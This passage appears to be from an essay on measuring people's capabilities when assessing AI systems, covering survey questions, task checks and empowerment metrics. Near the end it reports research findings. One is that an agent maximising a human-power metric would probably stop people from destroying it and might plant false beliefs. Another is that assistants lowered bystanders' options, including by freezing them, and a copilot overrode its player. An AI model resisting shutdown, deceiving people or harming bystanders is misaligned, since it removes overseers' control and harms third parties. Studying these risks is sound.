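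However, the search in step 2 can find only what the developers wrote down. If a team never considered whether patients own a freezer, its documents probably don't mention one. Starting from the advertised benefit also makes it easy to overlook capabilities that the product damages. Ratti and Graves acknowledge that capabilities are interrelated, and limited the example to health for simplicity. They suggest follow-up surveys of people who receive the meals, but patients take no part in the four steps.

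The philosopher Naomi Jacobs applied capabilities at the design stage, before there is a product to audit. Her capability sensitive design, published in 2020, builds on value sensitive design, Batya Friedman's method, in which designers study the values at stake, the people affected and the technical choices. Jenkins and Nericcio criticise value sensitive design for lacking a theory of which values matter and how much. Jacobs used Nussbaum's list to supply one. Her example was an imaginary mental health therapy chatbot. The designers would identify the capabilities it could affect, study how conversion factors differ among its users, and turn the findings into design requirements. Because the chatbot was hypothetical, the example can't show whether it would make people better off.

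Delft Design for Values (2025) published a booklet on the capability approach for researchers and teachers in design-oriented fields, which may also suit policymakers and practitioners. If an assessor arrives after a system is finished, the design methods are most useful as a source of questions for the vendor.

### Can the public check an open list?

Lundgard proposed a participatory process that goes further towards measurement than PACT. The affected people help to select the capabilities, and each capability gets an indicator, which may be a number, a rating or written testimony. The organisers can convert the indicators to a scale from 0 to 1 and combine them, or leave the testimony as it is. They redesign the system until everyone reaches a baseline, then raise the baseline. For an online hiring platform, the list might include completing the application test without difficulty and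 being able to contact a human recruiter. A blind applicant who uses a screen reader would also have to reach the baseline.

Lundgard also reports a serious criticism of open lists, mainly from philosophers who would measure justice by resources. They want a public standard that anyone can verify. Outsiders can easily check which of two people has more money, but they will struggle to compare two people on seven capabilities chosen at a meeting, some of them described only in testimony. The participants may also fail to agree on a list, which would make the open approach impractical.

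Lundgard has several replies. A standard simple enough for everyone to verify may leave out exactly the circumstances that make someone badly off, in which case a less exact one is better. A democratic process also makes the list public in another way, because people can see how it was made. If the participants disagree, the organisers still learn something about what matters to them. The approach has also worked elsewhere, for example in the United Nations' Human Development Index and in the design of communication technologies.

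The first reply is convincing for an assessment of one system, where nobody has to rank a whole population. The Human Development Index is weaker support because it combines the same few statistics for every country, which makes it close to a fixed list. The appeal to process helps the people who took part, but a tenant who reads the results a year later can't tell whether the discussion was open or the office had already decided. Lundgard recognises this danger and mentions "tokenism" and "participatory theater". Lundgard also argues that the AI industry can afford the cost. A large vendor can, but a small charity may have to make do with a few paid interviews and a published list.

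### What the selection record should contain

A written record can answer much of the criticism about legibility. It doesn't need to be long. For the rent-support system, the central part could be a table like this one, with imaginary entries:

| Capability | Who proposed it | Decision | What would count as a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get support before falling into arrears | Tenants, caseworkers | Assess | More eligible tenants wait past the day their rent is due |
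| Find out the reason for a refusal in time to appeal | Refused applicants | Assess | Fewer refused applicants can do so |
| Speak to a caseworker | Older tenants | Assess | The office cuts its opening hours |
| Use professional judgement | Caseworkers | Assess | Caseworkers can no longer overrule the system |
| Stay near family and friends | A tenants' association | Leave out for now: no data | More tenants have to leave the district |

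The last row matters most to an outside reader because it shows what the office considered and dropped. "No data" is an acceptable reason if the office also records who will try to collect some, and by when.

The rest of the record should explain how the table came about, including who made the final choice and whether that person gains from a good result. It should list the affected groups, including people the system refused and people who gave up. For each group, it should state how many people took part, how the office paid them and whether they could have stopped the project. It should also record any remaining disagreement in the words of those who lost the argument.

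The office should date and publish the record before collecting any results. It may add a capability later, since people often discover what they have lost because of a system only after living with it for a while. But it should mark every later change and give the reason, so that nobody can quietly remove a capability on which the system did badly.

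## Asking people what they are able to do

The housing office has now published the capabilities it will assess, including a refused tenant's ability to find out the reason in time to appeal. Its files show how many refused tenants appealed, but not how many of the others could have appealed and chose not to. Anyone trying to measure capabilities faces this difficulty, because functionings usually leave evidence but most of the options people turn down do not.

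An assessor can infer people's options from what they do or ask them directly. Al-Janabi, Keeley and colleagues (2013), in *Can capabilities be self-reported?*, noted that most researchers had inferred them, often from existing surveys. Inference is cheap and works well for some capabilities.

### What behaviour can show

Doing something shows that a person was able to do it at least that once, with whatever help she had. People who don't do it may still have had the option, as Rosa does when she takes her letters to her sister.

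Let C be the share of people who have a capability and p the share of those people who use it. The assessor observes only F, the share who show the functioning:

F = C × p, so C = F ÷ p

The share of people who are well nourished is a good guide to the share who can be, because almost everyone who can eat enough does so, apart from a few people who fast. If 90 per cent of a town's residents are well nourished, and they make up 98 to 100 per cent of those who could be, then between 90 and 92 per cent have the capability. Suppose instead that 30 per cent of residents use the phone assistant. Many people who could use it have no need to, so the users might be anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent of those who could. The share of residents who could use it then lies between 30 and 75 per cent, which is too wide to be much help.

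The housing office can use this reasoning to decide where it needs a survey. Nearly every eligible tenant who applies for rent support wants the money before the rent is due, so payment dates are good evidence of whether applicants can get it in time. The number of appeals is poor evidence of whether tenants can appeal, because some who could appeal choose to accept the refusal.

Comparing groups can also help. If dialect speakers get as many letters as their neighbours and have no other reason to want the assistant less, but use it a third as often, the gap probably reflects a difference in capability. But we can't tell from a high rate of use whether people had an alternative. A tenant who fills in an online form because the office has closed its counter looks the same in the files as one who preferred to.

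### Sixty questions built on Nussbaum's list

In 2005 the economist Paul Anand, with Graham Hunter and Ron Smith, looked for questions about capabilities in the British Household Panel Survey, which interviewed the same households every year. Some questions matched entries on Nussbaum's list of capabilities, and a wide range of the answers correlated with well-being, in slightly different ways for men and women. But large parts of the list had no matching question.

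Anand, Hunter and colleagues (2009), in *The Development of Capability Indicators*, therefore wrote a survey of their own. It has more than 60 indicators and covers all ten of Nussbaum's capabilities. The polling company YouGov put it online in February 2005, and 1,048 people in Britain completed it, which took each of them about 20 minutes. The questions collect several different kinds of evidence:

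| Subject | What respondents reported | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | Whether they can take part in political activities that affect them, if they want to | A capability |
| Company | Whether they meet friends or family at least monthly and, if not, why | A functioning and a reason |
| Imagination | How often they use it | A functioning |
| Safety | How likely they think they are to suffer a violent attack | An expectation |
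| Nature | Whether they value plants and animals | An attitude |

The political question comes closest to Sen's meaning, because the words "if I want to" distinguish having an option from choosing it. Asking people why they don't do something has a similar effect. For example, respondents are asked whether they eat fresh meat, chicken or fish at least twice a week. People who can't afford it score 0, while vegetarians and people who don't like it score 1.

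The scoring is less convincing when the obstacle is something other than money. Someone who has no time to prepare fresh food also scores 1, as if she had the capability, and so does someone who can't move home because the council is unlikely to rehouse her. Both questions count only a lack of money as an obstacle, although time and council policy can be conversion factors too.

A city that copied this rule could badly overestimate what its phone assistant had achieved. Suppose that, of 1,000 residents who cannot read, 400 use the assistant and 600 don't. Of those 600, 250 would rather ask a relative, 180 say that it doesn't understand them, 120 never have the phone to themselves, and 50 can't afford a phone. If the city counted only users, it would conclude that 40 per cent of these residents have the capability. Adding those who prefer to ask a relative raises the figure to 65 per cent.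 If only a lack of money counted as an obstacle, the figure would be 95 per cent, which would include 300 people who can't use the assistant for other reasons.

Anand and his co-authors also examined which indicators were associated with life satisfaction, rated from 1 to 7. They used a regression, which estimates how much satisfaction differs between people who are one step apart on an indicator but give the same answers on all the others. Many respondents had left out an answer required for the full model, so it included only 559 of them. It accounted for 61 per cent of the variation in satisfaction. After the researchers removed the weaker indicators step by step, 17 remained statistically significant, including adequate housing, sexual satisfaction and the love of one's family.

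With 60 indicators, about three would pass the usual 5 per cent test by chance even if none mattered, and removing the weaker ones step by step makes false positives more likely. Still, 17 is a lot, and most remained significant in further checks. Two lost their significance when the researchers accounted for income and other social characteristics, and one did when they accounted for personality.

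These results suggest that the answers contain real information. But life satisfaction is an odd standard for a measure of capabilities, given Sen's reasons for distrusting it. Being able to take part in politics had no detectable link with satisfaction, but few people would conclude that it doesn't matter. Gloomy respondents may also give low answers to everything, which would by itself link the indicators to satisfaction. Anand and colleagues included personality partly to deal with such differences, and they acknowledged that following the same people over time would have been better.

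*The measurement of capabilities* (Anand, Santos and Smith, 2009) reports further analysis of a British sample of about 1,000 adults. It identifies a group of people with low capabilities in every area of life, who also tended to have poor health and low incomes. An average for the whole city would hide such a group. The paper also reports that fear of future violence can be more strongly connected with well-being than past violence is. Expectations can restrict people in other ways too. For example, a tenant who believes the office will hold an appeal against her may never make one, even if the office has never treated anyone that way.

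### Shorter questionnaires from health research

Few cities could ask every resident 60 questions. ICECAP-A, a questionnaire that health economists developed for adults in general, has only five. They cover stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment, and each has four possible answers. For attachment, the answers range from "I can have a lot of love, friendship and support" to being unable to have any.

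Researchers used a technique called best–worst scaling to decide how much each level on the five questions should count towards a single score. Members of the British public read descriptions of imaginary lives, such as one with complete independence but little friendship, and picked the best and worst feature of each. A feature that people often choose as best, even beside other good ones, receives a high value. Scores range from 0 for someone at the bottom level on all five questions to 1 for someone at the top level on all five.

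Rosa's score would therefore depend on the public's view of what matters as well as on her own answers. If hardship had taught her to care little about independence, the weight given to independence wouldn't fall. But she could still report more independence than she has because she expects so little. The levels are also so broad that a real gain might not change her score. She might be independent "in a few things" both before and after the assistant arrives.

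OxCAP-MH, a questionnaire for mental health research based on Anand's survey, has 16 items on subjects such as safety, friendship, suitable housing and influence over local decisions. People rate each item from 1 to 5, so the total ranges from 16 to 80, and researchers usually convert it to a scale from 0 to 100. The Open University's *The Capabilities Measurement Project* lists several other versions of Anand's survey, including a Spanish one that about 1,000 adults in Argentina answered in 2007 and one for public health called OCAP-18.

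Judit Simon and colleagues developed OxCAP-MH alongside a randomised trial of community treatment orders, which require some patients with psychosis to accept supervised treatment after leaving hospital. An order might improve a patient's health but restrict her choices, and a health questionnaire would measure only the first effect. An assessment of Edith's monitoring system would have the same problem.

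In the first tests of OxCAP-MH, patients could complete the questionnaire, and its scores were reliable and valid. Scores are reliable if they stay about the same when a person's life hasn't changed, and valid if they relate to other measures as expected, for example by being lower among people with severe symptoms. Researchers have since used the questionnaire with refugees, people living with HIV and the general public during the Covid-19 lockdowns.

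An impact assessment also needs a questionnaire that is sensitive to change. Anand's survey collected each person's answers only once, so it can't show whether someone's score rises when her options increase. Researchers have mostly used the health questionnaires to study patients and treatments, and a scale that detects recovery from depression may not detect the effect of a new way to deal with letters. The city could test its chosen questionnaire by giving it to residents before and after an event that clearly widens their options, such as a move from temporary to permanent housing. If their scores hardly changed, an unchanged score after the launch of an AI system would be weak evidence that the system had no effect on people's options.

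### What people mean by "can"

To study how people arrive at their answers, Al-Janabi and his co-authors asked 34 people in the UK in late 2010 to think aloud while completing ICECAP-A and EQ-5D, a standard health questionnaire. Four researchers then looked for errors and for "struggles", in which a participant had difficulty but eventually reached a suitable answer.

| | ICECAP-A | EQ-5D |
|---|---|---|
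| Answers | 170 | 204 |
| Errors | 6 | 12 |
| Struggles | 10 | 3 |
| Share with a problem | 9% | 7% |

By this count, people find questions about capabilities only slightly harder than questions about health. Several participants clearly understood the difference between an option and a choice. One man said he could be fully independent because he knew how to cook and do the washing, but he hated the idea of having to.

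The count probably makes the capability questions look better than they are. The raters' agreement was only fair to moderate after correcting for chance. More importantly, many participants thought the questions were about their functionings. A woman who is asked about the friendship she could have may fluently describe the friendship she does have, and the raters may not notice that she misread the question.

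The word "can" was especially confusing in the attachment question. One participant said, "I don't really understand what the word can is doing in this question," and wondered whether it meant he was worthy of love. Some people thought about what they could do now, while others thought about their potential or their hopes. People have more options over a longer period, so two people in the same position could give different answers.

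Participants also disagreed about what counts as an obstacle. Some felt that family commitments prevented them from being fully independent, although they had chosen those commitments. Al-Janabi and colleagues draw on Nussbaum's distinction between internal capability, which is what a person is herself equipped to do, and combined capability, which also requires the right outside conditions. Rosa may know how to use the assistant but have no private place to discuss her rent arrears. If the city asks only whether she can use it, she could reasonably answer either yes or no.

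A more specific question reduces these errors. It should name the task, the period and the circumstances, as in "Could you do this at home this week without anyone overhearing?" Al-Janabi and his co-authors expected people to understand concrete questions, such as whether they can walk to the shops, better than abstract ones about achievement. But a concrete question covers only what it names. When participants answered the broad questions, they brought in work, travel and family life, and they seemed to think for longer.

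### Low expectations and untried options

A 77-year-old participant in the think-aloud study had to sit down for five minutes every half hour, but reported no problems with walking because he compared himself with other people his age. People's standards can also change over time, so their answers may change when their circumstances haven't, or stay the same when their circumstances have changed. Health researchers call this response shift.

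Al-Janabi and his co-authors found participants lowering their standards when they answered the health questionnaire, but not when they answered ICECAP-A. On ICECAP-A, older people reinterpreted "achievement" to mean health, hobbies or family rather than a career, which the researchers considered less worrying. This is only weak reassurance about adaptive preferences, because few participants were in poor health and someone who has never imagined a better life is unlikely to mention it while thinking aloud.

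Vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary people, can reveal whether people rate themselves by different standards. The city might describe Anna, who understands two out of three official letters and learns about the third when a reminder arrives. Residents rate Anna's ability to deal with her letters from 1 to 5, and then rate their own. Suppose Rosa gives herself 4 and Anna 5, while the retired solicitor gives himself 2 and Anna 1. Rosa's rating of herself is higher than his, but she places herself below Anna and he places himself above her.

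Using the same vignette before and after the launch also helps to detect a change in people's standards. If Rosa's rating of Anna falls from 5 to 3, the assistant has probably led her to expect more, and her rating of herself will understate her progress. The method works only if everyone imagines Anna in the same way and judges her as they judge themselves. It fails, for example, if Rosa thinks missing a letter is acceptable for herself but not for other people.

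People may also be wrong about options they have never tried. The best remedy is a task check, in which the assessor asks some of them to try. Imagine that 100 residents first say whether they could find the deadline in an official letter and then attempt it with the assistant:

| | Found the deadline | Didn't find it |
|---|---|---|
| Said they could | 50 | 20 |
| Said they couldn't | 12 | 18 |

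The survey estimate of 70 per cent is fairly close to the 62 per cent who succeeded, but only because many of the errors cancel out. Thirty-two people were wrong about what they could do. The city would need to know about the 20 who were overconfident, since they are likely to miss deadlines. The other 12 underestimated themselves, and the city should tell them they have an option they didn't know about.

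A task check may overstate what residents can do at home if they don't have a quiet room or a helpful interviewer there. It may also understate what they can do if nerves make them perform worse than usual. For some capabilities, a task check is impractical. The housing office can't refuse tenants support just to see whether they manage to appeal, but it could ask them to find the appeal form and explain what they would do next.

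Asking people why they don't do something is cheaper, but it relies on them knowing the reason. Rosa's neighbour might say he isn't interested in the assistant when he gave up because it didn't understand him. The interviewer could ask whether he has tried it, what happened, and whether he would use it if it understood his dialect. If he still says no, the assessor has better grounds for treating his not using it as a choice.

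None of these methods helps with people who never answer. For the think-aloud study, the researchers invited 600 people at random and received 51 responses, with women, people over 45 and people from better-off areas overrepresented. They then selected participants to make the sample more varied. Anand's survey was online, so people who couldn't read or had no internet access were unlikely to take part. A city that assessed Rosa's assistant with a web form would leave out most of the people the assistant was meant for.

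### What the UNDP survey measures

For its 2025 report on AI, UNDP surveyed 21,214 people in 21 countries, about 1,000 in each. A polling company conducted the survey between November 2024 and January 2025, by telephone everywhere except Germany and the United States, where people answered online. UNDP's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025) describes the method.

The questionnaire, UNDP's *AI & Human Development Survey 2025* (2025), covers knowledge of AI, trust, culture and work as well as use. These are the questions that come closest to people's options:

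| Question | Subject | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 11 | How often, and in which areas of life, people have used AI | Use |
| 12 | How likely they are to use it for purposes such as medical advice in the next year | Expected use |
| 14 | How much choice and control they feel they have over their lives | Perceived control in general |
| 15 | How much they think they will have in five years, as digital technologies spread | A forecast |
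| 16 | Whether they meet AI more than they want to, and feel able to control their interactions with it | Perceived control over AI |
| 21 | Whether AI will make them more productive, lead to new kinds of job or replace their current one | Expectations about work |

None of these questions shows whether a person has a real option to achieve a particular functioning. Question 14 concerns freedom, but it isn't about AI or any specific thing a person might do. Question 16 comes closest to an AI-specific capability, but a confident person may still be unable to switch off an AI system or reach a human, and the survey has no question about either.

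The figures for use also need care. UNDP reports the average share of people who use AI for education, health and work, grouping countries by their score on the Human Development Index (HDI):

| Countries' HDI | Used AI in the past month | Expect to use it within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Low and medium | 14.4% | 66.1% |
| High | 23.6% | 68.9% |
| Very high | 19.0% | 45.9% |

UNDP calls the difference between the two columns the expected increase in use. But one column covers a month and the other a year, so someone who uses AI for these purposes every few months could add to the expected increase without changing her habits. The wording also differs. For health, people reported whether they had encountered AI in health care services or applications, and then whether they were likely to use it for medical advice. A patient whose clinic uses a chatbot to book appointments might answer yes to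 the first question and no to the second.

In answers to Question 15, older people expect to lose more control over their lives than younger people do, and UNDP attributes the expected losses to AI. But a 75-year-old may expect less control in five years because of failing health. UNDP could have separated the two causes by asking a random half of the respondents the same question without mentioning technology. It is too late to do that now, but the raw answers are public on UNDP's *Explore and download survey data* (2025), so an analyst could at least compare older people who have health problems with those who don't.

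People in countries with a very high HDI tend to expect less control in future, while those in countries with a lower HDI tend to expect more. In *Human Development in the Age of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a set of answers to questions from the public, UNDP suggests one possible explanation, which is that people in richer countries may have more experience of automated decisions and people elsewhere may hope for better access to services. UNDP says that more research is needed and that the survey covers only perceptions, expectations and experiences.

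The survey is still useful as background. If most of a city's residents feel unable to control their dealings with AI, the city has good reason to investigate what they can actually do. A second round would also let UNDP check the forecasts people made for the following year. The newest report in the series, UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026), is about people and nature rather than AI.

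### Three questions a city could ask

A paper on household surveys from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, recommends asking about specific activities or areas of life instead of AI in the abstract. It also recommends testing how respondents understand the questions. Following that advice, a city could start with one question about Rosa's assistant:

> If a letter from the housing office came tomorrow, could you find out, without asking a relative, what you had to do before the deadline?

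The answers would be "yes, with the assistant", "yes, in another way", "no" and "don't know", and the interviewer would ask anyone who said no why. Because the question mentions relatives, Rosa can say yes even though she usually takes her letters to her sister. The question would miss mistakes that residents don't notice, so the city should combine it with a task check. For example, if the assistant misread a date, Rosa might still believe that she had understood the letter.

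For the system that screens rent-support applications, tenants may not know that software played any part in the decision. It is better to ask them about the decision itself:

> If the office refused you rent support and you thought it had made a mistake, could you get a member of staff to look at your case again before your next rent was due?

Most tenants have never faced a refusal and would have to guess whether they could get a review. The office should report their answers separately from those of tenants who have tried to get one, and ask those who tried what happened. Even when tenants can get a review, it may mean little if staff approve whatever the system recommends. To find out, the office would need to examine how often reviews change the result and whether the changes are correct.

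The last question concerns people who have come to rely on the assistant:

> If you stopped using the assistant next month, could you still deal with your letters?

Someone who says they couldn't manage without the assistant may have both gained a valuable option and become dependent on it. Someone who says they could may be thinking of an advice desk that has since closed, or a sister who is about to move away. People are also poor judges of skills they haven't used for a while. A resident who could once read simple letters may not realise that she has got worse at it, so the city would have to test her by giving her a letter to read without the assistant.

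Before using the questions, the city should try them on about a dozen residents who think aloud as they answer, including some who cannot read and some who have given up on the assistant. If several of them take "could you" to mean "would you be allowed to", the city can change the wording. The interviewers should read every question aloud, in the local dialect where necessary.

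## Measuring the range of options itself

All three of the city's questions depend on residents judging their own options correctly. Economists and computer scientists have tried to avoid this by measuring the set of options directly, without asking anyone how they feel about it. If that worked, an assessor could report that an AI system had increased people's options from, say, three to four.

### How three modest rules lead to counting

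The obvious measure is a count. The economists Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that anyone who accepts three plausible rules has to use it. An opportunity set is the list of options from which a person picks one, and the rules are:

1. Two sets with only one option each give the same freedom of choice, namely none.
2. A set of two options gives more freedom than either option alone.
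3. If two sets gain the same new option, whichever gave more freedom before still does, and a tie stays a tie.

Suppose Rosa's phone assistant can write to the housing office to ask for more time to pay, to dispute a bill or to request a meeting. Having only the request for time ranks equal to having only the dispute, by rule 1. If the meeting is added to both, the two pairs also rank equal, by rule 3. Changing one option at a time in this way shows that all sets of the same size rank equal. Having both the request for time and the dispute ranks above having only the request for time, by rule 2. If the meeting is added to both sides, the order stays the same by rule 3, so three options rank above two. The same step works at every size, so the ranking depends only on the number of options.

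An update could add ten more templates for requesting time that differ only in how they greet the official. Rosa would then have 13 options instead of three. A different update could add a single letter, an appeal against a refusal of rent support, which would give her four. Counting options would rank the ten templates far above the appeal.

Sen objected that an option shouldn't count as extra freedom if a person has no reason to want it, or if it barely differs from one she already has. He found it absurd that counting options treats a set of three she considers dreadful as offering as much freedom as a set of three she considers excellent. This problem starts with rule 1, which ignores what the single option is. Rule 3 then causes the problem with near-copies. A set containing only the request for time ties with a set containing only the dispute. If a copy of the request with a new greeting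 is added to both sets, they must still tie, although the first now offers nearly the same letter twice and the second offers two different letters.

### Diversity, reasonable preferences and sets that nobody can rank

The assessor could account for how different the options are by sorting similar ones into groups and counting the groups. Then the ten greetings add nothing and the appeal adds one. Someone still has to decide what counts as similar, and a person with more options can have less variety. Suppose one tenant can choose an appointment at 9:00, 9:10 or 9:20, and another can choose 9:00 or 18:30. The first tenant has more options, but the second has a wider range, which matters much more to anyone who works during the day. Range alone is also an inadequate measure, because an extra appointment at 13:00 would give the second tenant another option without widening the range.

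Another fix is to count an option only if a reasonable person might choose it over the others in the set. This excludes dreadful options without relying on what Rosa currently wants, so her low expectations can't reduce the count. In *Measuring Opportunity*, the economist Robert Sugden also looks beyond people's actual preferences, because they are often unstable or inconsistent. He argues for measuring a person's opportunity to satisfy preferences in general.

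But reasonable people want different things, so many sets of options cannot be ranked. *The Metric of Opportunity* (Sugden, 1998) takes up this problem. Suppose the city replaces the meeting request with the appeal letter. The change hurts a tenant who settles things best in person but helps one whom the office has refused. The more preferences an assessor accepts as reasonable, the more often such conflicts arise. If she accepts every possible preference, she can rank two sets only when one contains everything in the other, because any missing option could be exactly the one someone wants.

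The table compares the updates, assuming that nobody reasonable cares about the greeting:

| Update | Options | Different kinds of letter | Compared with no update |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | |
| Ten more greetings | 13 | 3 | No better |
| Appeal letter added | 4 | 4 | Better |
| Appeal letter replaces meeting request | 3 | 3 | No ranking |

Sugden's later work is more sceptical. The subtitle of *Opportunity as a space for individuality* (2003) mentions "the impossibility of measuring it", and Sugden (2010), in *Opportunity as mutual advantage*, argues that measures based on the contents of a set miss the open-ended side of opportunity. Rosa might use the assistant to read a recipe or a bus timetable, uses that nobody at the city would have listed. Sugden prefers an idea of opportunity that doesn't require a list of options, and would discuss fair distribution in terms of real income.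 Anyone persuaded by Sen's bicycle example will find that hard to accept, because income, like a bicycle, is only a resource.

Sen accepted that many sets can't be ranked, but he still thought it worth ranking those that can. A partial ranking can settle some comparisons and leave others open, and forcing answers to those would only add false precision. In the table, the city can choose the added appeal letter over the ten greetings without deciding how an appeal compares with a meeting.

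It also matters who chooses among the options. *Ranking Sets of Objects*, by Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, surveys rankings of opportunity sets together with rankings for choice under complete uncertainty, where a person knows the possible outcomes but not which one will occur. The mathematics is similar, but a long list of possible outcomes gives a tenant no freedom if the office's software selects one regardless of what she does.

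### Empowerment, a measure in bits

Counting options treats one that works half the time like one that always works. Empowerment, a measure from machine learning that Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005, takes reliability into account. It is the maximum information that a person's actions can carry about the later state of the world. An observer who sees only how things turned out could try to work out what the person did. If every action leads to its own outcome, the observer can tell exactly, and empowerment is high. Empowerment is zero when the outcome is the same whatever the person does, because the observer then learns nothing about her action.

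When actions have certain results, the formula is simple:

empowerment = log₂(number of different states the person can reach)

Eight reachable states give 3 bits and sixteen give 4, so going from 8 to 16 adds one bit, the same as going from one to two. Unreliable actions give fewer bits. If Rosa can answer yes or no and the assistant always understands her, she has 1 bit. If it mishears one answer in ten, she has about 0.53 bits. If it mishears half, she has none, because its response no longer depends on what she said.

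When results are certain, empowerment ranks sets of options exactly as counting does. If each letter counts as a separate state, the ten greetings would raise Rosa's empowerment from 1.6 bits to 3.7, while the appeal would raise it only to 2.

An example in *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020), an early use of empowerment for assisting people, shows why that condition is important. A robot controls four doors and helps a person most by opening B and C. She is too big for door A, and door D leads to the same place as C. Door D adds nothing because the paper describes the world by where the person ends up. If it had also recorded which door she used, D would have counted as a new state. An assessor has to make the same decision about Rosa's greetings, so the measure still depends on a judgement about similarity.

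Du and colleagues wanted an assistant that could help without guessing the person's goal. In a small simulated grid, the assistant could move four blocks that surrounded a person. An assistant that raised her empowerment got her to her goal in all 100 trials, in 4.8 steps on average. One that tried to infer her goal from two candidates was faster, at 2.6 steps, and also always succeeded if the true goal was one of the two. If it wasn't, the success rate fell to 55 per cent, because the assistant sometimes put a block on her goal.

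The researchers then asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a difficult video game about landing a spacecraft, with a software copilot. Empowerment took too long to compute, so they rewarded the copilot for a rough substitute, the variation in where the lander ended up across ten random continuations. Players landed successfully 33 per cent of the time with this copilot and 17 per cent with one trained without this reward. They also rated their own control higher, at 4.7 against 3.6 out of 7, but this difference wasn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of survey questions.

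When Du and colleagues gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot tended to override the player and hover. A hovering lander keeps many positions within reach, but the player can't achieve the game's goal, which is to land.

### From grids to programming assistants

Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Empowered Agents* that most earlier research on empowerment used worlds small enough to list every state in a table. They trained software agents in a larger world, the video game Crafter, where agents that maximised their own empowerment learned to build a house. But an AI system that gains control over its surroundings may leave people with less, so readers of an empowerment figure should check whose empowerment it measures.

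In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) focused instead on the programmer's empowerment. Coding assistants often write a long block of code that starts well and then implements the wrong thing. Ellis and colleagues reasoned that a programmer has little influence over the result while typing predictable lines. They therefore trained language models to complete only the predictable code and stop where the programmer had a real decision to make.

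They first tested this on 554 competitive programming problems, with another language model acting as the programmer. The simulated programmer's success rate was on average 192 per cent higher than with an assistant trained in the ordinary way on the same kind of code. They then asked 18 people to try the new assistant and a comparison model that made suggestions of limited length, and 78 per cent said they would enjoy using the new one more. The new assistant made fewer suggestions per person (about 208, compared with 333), and people accepted a larger share of them (8.1 per cent, compared with 6.2 per cent).

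This is good evidence that people like an assistant that stops at the right point. It is weaker evidence about capabilities, because a programmer can like and keep a suggestion without becoming able to build anything she couldn't build before. Predictability is also only a rough guide to what people can safely hand over, since a beginner may need practice writing the routine lines that the assistant writes for her.

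### Counting the goals a person can reach

Empowerment doesn't refer to anyone's goals. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, start from them. For each goal a person might have, they estimate the probability V that she would reach it if she tried. They then square the probabilities, add them up and take the logarithm:

power = log₂(V₁² + V₂² + …)

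Someone who can reach either of two goals for certain has 1 bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, has log₂(4 × ½²) = 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities gives reliable options more weight. To combine several people's power, Heitzig and Potham use a formula that protects those with the least. If one person loses her last choice between two options, no gain to another person who already has such a choice can make up for it.

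They tested this in one small grid, where a locked door kept a simulated person from her goal. The robot did not know the goal, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, by Heitzig and Potham (2026), is a purely theoretical paper that links the metric to Sen's approach and derives much of it from axioms. One result concerns the length of a menu. People make mistakes, and a longer menu gives them more ways to make one. Suppose Rosa is seven times as likely to pick the letter she needs as any particular wrong one. Leaving aside delays, her power would be:

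| Letters on the menu | Chance of picking the right one | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 in 9 | 0.86 bits |
| 4, with the appeal | 7 in 10 | 0.97 bits |
| 13, with ten more greetings | 7 in 19 | 0.82 bits |

The ten greetings now make her worse off, and the best menu for her has six letters. This improves on counting but doesn't fully answer Sen. The greetings lower her score because they confuse her, not because they are worthless. A resident who never picked the wrong letter would still get full credit for all 13.

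Heitzig and Potham choose not to list central capabilities, which they consider difficult, and they count the need for such a list as a drawback of London and Heidari's approach. Their metric covers any condition a person might want. An assessor using it would not have to argue about which capabilities matter, but the ability to change a ringtone would count as much as the ability to keep one's home.

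Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a system pursuing their metric might misbehave. It would probably stop people from destroying it, since they would then permanently lose its help. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if this made their goals easier to reach. And because the metric includes everything people can do with the system's help, depending on the system doesn't reduce their measured power unless the designers account for the possibility that it will fail.

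### Other people's options

An assistant can give its user more options by taking some from another person. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested this in 400 randomly generated layouts of a five-by-five grid. Each contained a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. Assistants trained to raise the user's empowerment lowered the bystander's in 27 to 56 per cent of layouts, depending on what the assistant could do. Assistants trained to infer the user's goal lowered the bystander's empowerment in 49 to 96 per cent. The 96 per cent figure came from assistants that could freeze the bystander for three turns.

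Yang and colleagues compared these assistants with one that acted at random, so the percentages don't measure how bystanders would have fared with no assistant. They also trained the assistant to raise the sum of both people's empowerment. In about half of the layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, the bystander now gained, but the user reached fewer goals.

The same thing could happen with a scarce public service. If Rosa's assistant books places at the advice desk as soon as they open, residents who telephone will find none left. An assessor who measured only the assistant's users would record a gain.

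### What an assessor could do with these measures

A score in bits would make a poor target for a contract, because a vendor paid by the bit would have a reason to add options that are no use to anyone. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives the example of a person with four possible goals and three turns. In one arrangement, she controls seven switches that have nothing to do with her goals. She can flip one switch or none on each turn, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. In the other, the switches don't work, but she can reach any of the four goals. She either reaches one of them on one of the three turns or reaches none, which gives only 13 possible histories, or 3.7 bits. A system that maximised empowerment would choose the first arrangement, even though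 the switches don't help her reach any goal.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also propose a figure that a city could calculate from the logs of a working system. The calculation uses how often people get what they were trying to get and how often they would get it by chance. Suppose residents use the assistant for four purposes, each session serves one purpose on average, and 80 per cent of sessions serve the purpose the resident had in mind, compared with 25 per cent by chance. The formula then gives at least 0.96 bits, out of a possible 2, as the amount of information the outcomes provide about what people wanted.

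But an assistant that always did one of the three wrong things would also score about 0.42 bits, because its behaviour would still depend on the resident's purpose. For an assessor, comparing 80 per cent with 25 per cent is more useful than the figure in bits. This comparison still involves some asking, because someone has to find out what each resident wanted. It also leaves out Rosa's neighbour, who gave up on the assistant and no longer appears in the logs.

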